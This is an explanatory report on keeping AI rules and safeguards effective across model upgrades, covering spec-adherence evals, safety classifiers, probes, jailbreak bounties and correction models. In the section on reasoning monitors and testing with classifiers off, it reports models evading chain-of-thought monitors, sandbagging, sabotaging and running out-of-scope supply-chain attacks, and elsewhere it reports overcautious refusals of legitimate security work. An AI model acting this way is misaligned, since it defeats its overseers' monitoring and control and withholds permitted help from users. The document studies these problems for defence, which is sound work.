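
The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell is split almost equally between the two old middle cells. The goal of De Blanc's agent was to stand at the right end, so its old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. After translation they are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still heads for the right end, as its designer would want.

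Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in old cell 3. The translated utilities, in the third row of the table, are 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent goes to new cell 4. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions referred to the same cell when there were only four cells, so the designer had no reason to choose between them. Langosco's yellow line was similarly ambiguous between colour and shape.

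If the corridor had kept its four cells, only one mapping would have reproduced every prediction, because the agent can tell any two cells apart by moving and looking. In other cases, several mappings reproduce every prediction. For example, suppose an agent is always in one of two identical-looking rooms and can pull a lever to move to the other. Its goal gives room A a utility of 1 and room B a utility of 0. The new ontology has the same structure, with rooms C and D. Matching C to A and D to B preserves every prediction, and so does matching C to B and D to A. If the agent is in room C, it should stay there under the first mapping but pull the lever under the second. De Blanc requires the mapping to ignore the names of states, so his method cannot choose between the two mappings.

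Sometimes no adequate translation exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear version of the problem, in which a translation must always calculate the old model's features correctly from the new model's. If the old finance model tracked total spending and the new one tracks rent and food separately, addition is a valid translation. If the old model tracked rent and food separately and the new one tracks only the total, a goal such as "keep food below 500" has no translation. A total of 1,300 could be 900 for rent and 400 for food, which meets the goal, or 700 for rent and 600 for food, which does not.

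The difficulty remains when a goal describes its target in general terms instead of naming a state. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers a goal that refers to whichever part of the environment the agent cannot observe directly. Once the agent has learned its own model of the environment, that description may match one variable in the model, several or none.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large ontologies. His corridor example is only an analogy for a model upgrade, because language models do not contain a list of states with utilities attached. They also have an advantage over his agent because they learn from human writing how people use words, so a new model will almost certainly understand "rent" much as the old one did.

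Problems are more likely when a new model draws finer distinctions, or can do things the rule's author never considered. "Never move money without the user's confirmation" clearly covers a bank transfer. It is less clear whether the rule covers moving savings between the user's own accounts, or authorising another agent to pay bills for the next year. The company can reduce this uncertainty by adding examples, explaining the rule's purpose, and checking how each new model handles doubtful cases.

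### The constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a long document describing how their models should behave, and both documents outlast individual models. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the company's Model Spec sets out how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them, respect users' freedom and behave safely. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgement, and hopes that Claude will have the values, knowledge and wisdom to act well in all circumstances.

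These documents resemble a language agent's goal file, but they usually affect behaviour differently. The agent's program puts its goals into the context each time the model acts, whereas a developer uses its document mainly to decide how to train a model. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that such documents are usually written for people, and that the model may not have access to them when it answers. Editing a goal file can therefore change an agent's next action, but editing the Model Spec may not affect a model that OpenAI has already trained.

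Each new model has to be taught the document that states its goals, and the training method affects how well that teaching carries over to new situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test prompts greatly reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail, but did not improve its results on a separate set of alignment tests. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, did improve behaviour in situations unlike the training material. Two models trained on the same constitution by different methods could therefore apply it differently in unfamiliar cases.

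The documents also change. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a living document, and a company that compares two models against it needs to know which version each one learned from.

### How closely successive models follow the same rules

OpenAI has published the clearest comparison across model generations. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the Model Spec. In one conversation, the developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, whatever happens, and the user asks for three, so a model that writes three fails. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer counted as compliant if the median grade was 6 or 7.

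| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 was a clear improvement over GPT-4o. After that, the Instant line gained two points and the Thinking line lost two. Two points is about 12 of the 596 conversations, so either change could be chance.

An overall score can also hide changes that matter to a particular customer. If a new model corrected 30 of its predecessor's failures but failed 42 conversations that the old one had handled correctly, the score would fall by only two points, although 72 results had changed. A company whose most important rule was tested in one of those 42 conversations would find the new model much worse.

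Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores. They used simple everyday requests, left out images and agent tasks, and did not weight the conversations by importance. OpenAI had also revised the Model Spec since it trained the older models, which accounts for some of their lower scores. The grader was also the highest-scoring of the six models. Staff checked the grading guidelines against human judgements, but that does not rule out that the grader favoured answers like its own.

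Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, ran an outside test with harder questions and a different grader. They turned the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec into prompts ranging from direct requests to deliberate pressure to break the rule, and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the answers. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 on the same rules at the mildest and strongest levels. GPT-4o broke the Spec's firm requirements in 41.5% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 31.7%. Two Claude models, which Anthropic had not trained on the Spec, broke them in 22.0% and 23.2%.

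The GPT-4o snapshot predates the version of the Model Spec used in the test by sixteen months, while GPT-5.5 appeared four months after it, so some of the improvement may come from training on a text closer to that version. GPT-4o's full run included 160 tests of firm requirements across four levels of pressure. The comparison uses two of those levels, or roughly 80 tests, and the gap between the models is about eight answers. Across all the rules in the comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 9 points higher (95% interval: 4.5 to 13.7).

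The measured rate of violations depends considerably on which model is the judge. When three models graded the same sample, GPT-4o's rate of broken firm requirements was 35.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, and 22.5% and 42.5% with the other two. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so Rhodes and Singer trust comparisons made by one judge more than any single percentage. They also note that turning rules into tests tended to remove qualifications, which makes models look less compliant than they are.

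Both studies suggest that OpenAI's newer models follow its written rules better than GPT-4o did, but neither suggests that every upgrade brings an improvement.

Anthropic also reports mixed results for Claude Sonnet 5, which adheres to the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (the instructions that a developer places at the start of the context). In cybersecurity coding tests, it refuses malicious requests much more reliably but also refuses more legitimate ones, which is a loss for customers who do security work.

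Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the company's method, describes how one model constructs situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. These situations are a better test of whether a model has learned the constitution itself than questions any well-behaved model would answer correctly. Each conversation is scored from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions.

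Earlier figures are hard to compare with these. *SpecEval* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average and that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time. The study predates Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, so its 84% refers to an earlier version.

Chan doubts that outsiders can easily interpret such numbers, since even the difference between 95% and 98% may mean little. He warns that pressure to publish good scores could lead developers to make their rules vaguer. He suggests that companies building on these models might publish their own rules and test results. These could be more useful than the large developers' scores, because a company that handles household payments, for example, knows which mistakes would seriously harm its users.

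## Safety classifiers that run beside the model

A company can use a second model to enforce a rule, so that the rule holds whichever main model the company uses. The household finance assistant's payment checker works this way. Large developers use similar classifiers on their own models, mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. They have published a good deal about how these classifiers work. Some newer designs, however, depend on the model they protect.

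### From a written policy to a decision

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a classifier. Anthropic starts with a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. (Anthropic trains Claude itself on a different document, also called a constitution.) In an example about chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted topics, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

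The researchers then turn the list into training examples. A model without safety training writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and reword the examples to make them more varied, and a model writes imitation attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune a language model on the full collection to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones.

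The first system had two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message before the protected model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, and after each fragment it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

For an answer of T fragments, the output classifier makes T estimates, p₁ to p_T. In training, each estimate adds a penalty of −log pₜ if the whole answer is harmful, or −log(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless. For a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace pₜ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where cutting off an answer is final even if the next words would have been innocent.

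Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. The share of attacks a classifier blocks therefore means little without the share of ordinary requests it refuses.

### What the first classifiers blocked and what they cost

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got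 six answers across all their reports.

One reported attempt to bypass the classifiers seemed at first to have succeeded because a fault in the surrounding program let through up to 128 more fragments of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. A company that reconnects its classifier to a new model has to retest that program too.

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a better version with more permitted topics, more varied examples and new thresholds. They fine-tuned it from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used it to guard an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 attack prompts made with techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' training examples. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of them,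 compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

The 0.38-point increase in refusals was for chemical weapons alone. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's broader constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The extra refusals fell more heavily on people with legitimate questions about chemistry, which an average over all conversations does not show.

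Another comparison measures the effects of the protected model's safety training and the classifiers separately. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. An upgrade replaces the safety training, which lowered the rate by about two points here, but leaves the classifiers in place. However, participants wrote these prompts to get past a guarded system, so the sample may understate how well safety training works against ordinary harmful requests.

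### A newer system that reads the model's internal numbers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. A single classifier now reads the question and answer together, because some answers are recognisable as harmful only alongside the question. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive one.

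In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe. While a language model processes each fragment, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies every activation by a number learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b come from training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The protected model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

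The table compares the four designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
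| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. There is much less evidence that the probe made the system harder to break, because testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries, when they would have expected 1.7 at the rate of the design above it. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the new design explains little of that difference.

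Testers in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the programme had missed some attacks. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK institute bypassed every system it tested, though the time this took rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

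The first design in the table guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second guarded Claude Opus 4. The researchers consider the comparison fair because they think the strength of a guarded system depends mainly on the classifier. If they are right, a good classifier should keep most of its value when the model is upgraded. One could test this directly by attaching the same unchanged classifier to two models and attacking both in the same way.

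A probe cannot be transferred this way. The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since retired, and w was fitted to that model's activations. As with an adapter, w may not match a successor's dimensions, and it may not work even if it does.

Anthropic can train a new probe from the old constitution and the old labelled examples, and Cunningham and colleagues found that about a quarter of their examples was enough. The separate classifier can stay, but the probe makes up 55% of the final score and the classifier 45%, so the company would need to check the thresholds again. The combined detector takes less compute and is also better, because the probe and the classifier each catch some of what the other misses.

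### Policies that the classifier reads each time

Changing a rule in one of Anthropic's classifiers requires generating new examples and retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that avoid this. The developer supplies a written policy with the text to check, and the model reasons through the policy and gives a verdict. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from examples that people have labelled.

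Suppose the finance company decides that moving savings between a user's own accounts should no longer need confirmation. If the company used gpt-oss-safeguard as its checker, it would add a sentence to the policy, and the next check would use the new wording. The company can also download the model and run it on its own machines, so no developer can retire it.

The drawbacks are lower accuracy on some tasks and more computation. In its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them.

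| Model | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |

This scoring is strict. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 46% of the time. Still, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for complex risks. Reading and reasoning also take time, so OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses its Safety Reasoner on what they select. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some of its launches.

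When OpenAI upgrades its own models, it often starts the new model under a stricter policy with a lot of checking, then relaxes the policy as it learns what goes wrong in practice. A classifier with the policy trained into it would need retraining each time the policy changed.

A classifier that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the user text it checks. OpenAI tested whether its models would keep to the developer's instruction when a user's message tried to override it. The smaller safeguard model did so 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was trained from. These tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the figures may not apply to classification. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including policy language that does not match the policy it received.

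When the company replaces the checker itself, the policy can move to the next one unchanged, though the new checker may interpret it differently.

### Passing the assessment to the protected model

A safety layer that can only allow or block a doubtful request risks either helping a dishonest user or turning away an honest one. Some layers therefore have other options. *PRIME Guardrails*, for example, proposes rewriting. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) have a separate model write a short report on each request. If the request is clearly unsafe, the program refuses it. Otherwise, the program places the report in front of the user's message, and the protected model reads both before it answers.

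The researchers built a fast version and a slow one. In the fast version, a small model called Qwen3Guard labels the request safe, unsafe or controversial in a report of about 28 tokens (text fragments). In the slow version, an agent examines the request with several tools and writes a longer report, which averages about 303 tokens with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model and 186 with GPT-OSS-20B.

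Xu and colleagues tested both versions on four protected models. They treated each model as a black box, so the defence could change what the model read but not its weights. They used two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and GPTFuzz, and five families of attack. For one of the models, Qwen3-Thinking, the averages over the five families were as follows.

| Defence | Successful attacks, AdvBench | Successful attacks, GPTFuzz |
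|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 80% |
| Short report | 54% | 48% |
| Long report, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 19% |
| Long report, GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 19% |

The reports helped every protected model, but some more than others. Against one family of attacks on GPTFuzz, the short report cut the success rate from 43% to 8% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 77% to 38% on DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same developer. Qwen3Guard reads only the request, so its verdict does not depend on which model it protects. The gap must come mostly from differences in how well the protected models resist attacks unaided and how much a warning changes their responses. A company that switched from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 and kept the same guard could see several times as many successful attacks.

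A wrong label may also do harm. In one case that Xu and colleagues describe, the fast guard labelled a disguised harmful request as safe, and the protected model then praised the request. They do not show how the model would have answered without the label, but a false assurance from a trusted source could plausibly make a model less careful.

The measurements also have weaknesses. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals, so a vague and useless answer could count as a success. The experiments used only attacks, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly, and they did not measure how often the reports would make a model refuse harmless requests.

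### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards, according to its announcement in NetChoice's *Anthropic Introduces Claude*. Anyone with a suitable subscription can use Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow that work.

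The pair is good evidence that a developer can change what a model will do for different customers without changing its weights. Both sets of safeguards guard the same model, so the pair is not evidence that they would work on a different one, as they would have to if the model were upgraded and the safeguards stayed the same.

Anthropic tends to change the model and its safeguards together. Axios reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions when it released the 5.1 versions. If a customer's requests failed more often, or less often, after the customer moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the model or the safeguards could be the reason.

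A safety layer can depend on an older model. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, ITPro reported that its safeguards would send high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8. If the safeguards still do this when Anthropic retires Opus 4.8, Anthropic will need another model that is safe enough to answer those requests.

### What the protected model still determines

A new model may produce output unlike anything in the classifier's training examples. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on a chatbot with preset questions, and they leave open how well the classifiers would work in other settings. Agents can be harder to check. For example, the finance assistant's old model might request each payment in a fixed form that the checker can detect. If its successor can write and run small programs, a payment could be one line in a script, which the checker might miss.

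gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text, so it cannot check a model's image output. It may also work less well in some languages. On a general knowledge test in 14 languages, the larger safeguard model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI ran that test in a chat setting, not to measure classification, but a checker that understands Yoruba less well will probably miss more harmful content in it. Upgrading to a main model that speaks Yoruba well would then attract users whom the checker protects poorly.

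Greater capability can also weaken a safety layer. Cunningham and colleagues examined two attacks of a type that could get past the older classifiers, and found that both greatly reduced the protected model's performance. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 49% and 32% under the two attacks. Part of the protection therefore came from the model's own limits. If a successor performed better under the same attacks, an attacker would get more useful answers even if the classifier caught just as many attempts.

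### Reasoning that is harder to read

Some safety layers also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering or acting. This can reveal a harmful plan before the model carries it out, if the text reflects what the model will do.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring has become harder. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

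These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI now monitors every request from outside customers in which Astra uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

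A developer's choice of architecture (the basic design of a model's calculation) may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which repeat part of the calculation internally before producing the next fragment of text. The model can then do more of its work without leaving any text. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. A monitor that reads reasoning would have nothing to read on such a model, even if it had worked well on the previous one.

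### Behaviour with the classifiers switched off

Testers sometimes switch off a model's classifiers. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this to measure underlying capability. The results apply to the model without its classifiers and can change sharply from one version to the next.

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment in a simulated computer environment. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other programs rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. AISI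 cautions that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. The reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Under a rule like the finance assistant's, a new model may ask for confirmation more consistently than the old one and still accept a reply that is not a confirmation.

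OpenAI's own testing suggests the opposite. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. The tests set different tasks, so both results may be correct. A company could not use either result to predict how an upgrade will affect behaviour on its own tasks.

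The models have also become more capable. In another test, again with safeguards disabled, AISI told the models to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the models were following instructions, the test measures skill and not misbehaviour. The network also had no security staff to respond, and a fault in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

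These tests don't measure what the classifiers would have stopped, but they do show how much more a layer may have to stop after an upgrade. If a layer blocked 90% of supply-chain attacks from either model, about 0.6% of runs would end in a successful attack at Sol's rate of 6.3%, and about 2.9% at Astra's rate of 29.2%. The layer would have to block about 98% of Astra's attacks to bring the figure back to 0.6%. A tester could measure the share a layer actually blocks for each model by running the same tasks on both models with the classifiers on and again with them off.

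## A correction model trained once and attached to many models

Unlike a classifier, which can only block a bad answer, a correction model can write a better one. It reads the user's question and the main model's answer, then writes the version that the user sees. Because it needs only text, a company can place it behind any model, including one that it rents and cannot fine-tune. To preserve its fraud policy, the finance company could train a small corrector on answers that misapplied the policy, each paired with a better answer, and keep using the corrector after replacing the main model.

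Welleck and colleagues trained a separate corrector in 2022. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that this corrector worked on a larger model about as well as one trained for that model. In 2024, Ji, Chen and colleagues tried the idea on eleven models in *Aligner*.

### How Aligner learns to correct

Each training example consists of a question x, an original answer y and a corrected answer c. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions and generated answers with several open models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to be more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving good answers as they were. This produced about 50,000 examples.

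The corrector's edits reflect opinions as well as safety rules. When a parent complained that their daughter had secretly watched YouTube, Alpaca's answer was to take away her tablet. Aligner rewrote the answer to suggest an honest conversation and a way for her to earn the tablet back. Anyone who keeps a corrector when replacing the main model also keeps the opinions of the people and models that wrote the corrector's training examples.

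Training adjusts the corrector's weights, φ, to make the corrected answers as probable as possible, given the questions and original answers. It does this by minimizing

L(φ) = −E[log μ(c | y, x)]

where μ is the probability that the corrector assigns to c, and E is the average over all the examples. The main model does not appear in the formula, so the company doesn't need access to its weights. The cost of training the corrector also does not depend on the main model's size.

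Ji and colleagues justify leaving the main model out as follows. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the main model writes y. The pair of models can arrive at c through many different original answers, so the probability that they produce c is at least the probability of doing so through the one in the training example. Taking logarithms gives

−log π′(c | x) ≤ −log μ(c | y, x) − log π(y | x)

where π′ describes the two models together. Only the middle term depends on the corrector, so training can ignore the last one. However, the last term becomes large if the main model would almost never write y. A successor that no longer makes the mistakes in the training examples is in exactly this position, and the formula then guarantees very little about how well the corrector will work on it.

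Ji and colleagues first train the corrector to copy the original answer, then train it to make corrections. The copying warm-up improved the final results on two sets of safety questions, though the researchers found it hard to determine how many copying examples to use.

Correcting may be easier to learn than answering because the draft already contains most of what the user needs. The corrector can copy the facts and structure, and use its limited capacity to find and replace the parts that break its principles. On unfamiliar subjects, it can fall back on copying. This argument works best for faults visible in the text, such as insults. A wrong figure in a tax calculation is hard to notice without redoing the calculation.

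### One corrector on eleven models

Ji and colleagues built correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights and attached each to the same eleven models without retraining. GPT-4 compared each original answer with its corrected version for helpfulness and harmlessness, and human annotators checked the verdicts. The score is the corrected version's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons. A score of +20% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons, or 20 wins and 80 draws.

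At least six of the eleven models had also written original answers for the training data, so their results are weaker evidence about how the corrector handles a new model. The table separates them from the other five and gives results for the 7-billion-weight corrector, averaged over two sets of 700 safety questions.

| Main model | Wrote original answers for training? | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
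|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | No | +64% | +36% |
| GPT-4 | No | +17% | +27% |
| Beaver-7B | No | +15% | +9% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | +9% | +8% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | No | −1% | +3% |
| Average of the other six | Yes | +23% | +30% |
| Average of all eleven | | +22% | +24% |

The five unfamiliar models gained 17% in harmlessness on average, compared with 30% for the six familiar ones. Part of that gap comes from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training and so had more room to improve. The unfamiliar models' average gain in helpfulness depends heavily on Claude 2, and is about 10% without it. Claude 2's answers were very short, and correction more than tripled their average length, so much of its gain may have come from added detail. Length cannot explain all the gains, since correction made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers about a quarter shorter.

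The paper's abstract reports a much larger average gain in helpfulness, 68.9%. That figure comes from two other tests, one of empathetic replies and one of dialogue summaries.

GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote about 43% of the corrections in the training data, so it may have favoured a style the corrector learned from it. Human annotators who did not know which answer was which gave similar scores for four of the models, which makes this less of a worry.

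A small corrector could make GPT-4's answers safer and fuller, but it was much less useful where the main model needed knowledge. With the 7-billion-weight corrector, GPT-4 improved by only 0.1% on a set of maths problems and scored 1.2% lower on a test of truthfulness. Llama2-7B-Chat, a far weaker model, gained 12.8% on the same maths problems.

A company that can fine-tune its new model could also use the corrector once, to rewrite a batch of answers for training. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B to reproduce corrected answers, it gained 14% in helpfulness and 64% in harmlessness. When they instead used DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, helpfulness fell by 51% because the model became overcautious. Using the corrector once would save the cost of running a second model, but the company's policy would again be stored in weights that the next upgrade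 replaces.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects an answer only after it is complete. If the main model makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, it continues from that mistake, and the corrector must repair everything that follows. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the corrector after each sentence. The main model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the program adds the result to the answer. The main model then continues from the corrected text as though it had written that text itself.

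This leaves more of the work to the main model, because correcting one step may be enough for it to continue correctly. A corrector with 8 billion weights raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points on 700 maths questions, or about 25 more correct answers. A corrector with 70 billion weights did little better, gaining 3.6 points after 15 rounds of correction and 4.1 after 20.

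With Aligner, the first word took ten times as long to appear, and each fragment of text took 1.25 times as long on average.

The safety results are less convincing. Lou and colleagues report that a corrector with 2 billion weights improved Llama2-70B-chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, but both figures come from a single round of correction. Results from some of the other rounds follow.

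| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +70.9% | −32.7% |
| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 4 | +73.4% | −23.1% |
| 6 | +51.0% | −12.0% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |

The harmlessness score was negative in six of the seven rounds from 0 to 6. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation, and the later fall in helpfulness to wordy answers. Whatever the cause, a company would have to choose the number of rounds carefully, and the best number for one main model might be wrong for its successor.

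Stream Aligner also needs more from the main model than Aligner does, because the program must be able to supply the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it. If the new model's provider doesn't allow this, the company can't use the method, even though the corrector is unchanged.

### Adapters that read the main model's internal numbers

A correction model processes every question and answer from scratch, although the main model has already done much of the same work. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters, developed at Apple, that reuse that work by taking the main model's activations as input. Anthropic's probe also uses the main model's activations, but the adapters compute more than a weighted sum.

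Their best classifier is a small version of the main model that runs beside it. A language model computes in successive stages, called layers, and the classifier takes the activations from every layer as input. It adds less than 1% to the computation, whereas a separate classifier as large as the main model adds 100%.

Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a classifier ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The adapter for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.88 at detecting factual errors in summaries. A separate classifier of about the adapter's size scored 0.61, and one as large as the main model also scored 0.88. For two other main models, the large classifier was slightly better than the adapter.

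Another kind of adapter changes the answer as the main model writes it. For each possible next fragment, the main model computes a score z and the adapter computes its own score z′. The program combines them as

λz + (1 − λ)z′

and converts the results into probabilities. At λ = 1 the main model writes alone, and at λ = 0 the adapter's scores decide. In the most effective arrangement, the classifier reads the request first, and the program switches to the adapter's scores only if the request looks unsafe. Ordinary requests then get the main model's usual answers.

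Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, which had no explicit safety training.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Conversation quality | Harmful answers (lower is safer) | Safety under jailbreak prompts | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 0.58 | 15% | None |
| Safety training in the model's weights | 6.37 | 0.04 | 66% | None |
| Classifier and small adapter | 6.89 | 0.04 | 74% | Under 2% |
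| Classifier and copy of the last two layers | 7.07 | 0.11 | 55% | Under 8% |

The small adapter matched or beat ordinary safety training on both safety tests and reduced the model's conversational quality less. An adapter like this would suit a phone or another device with little computing power.

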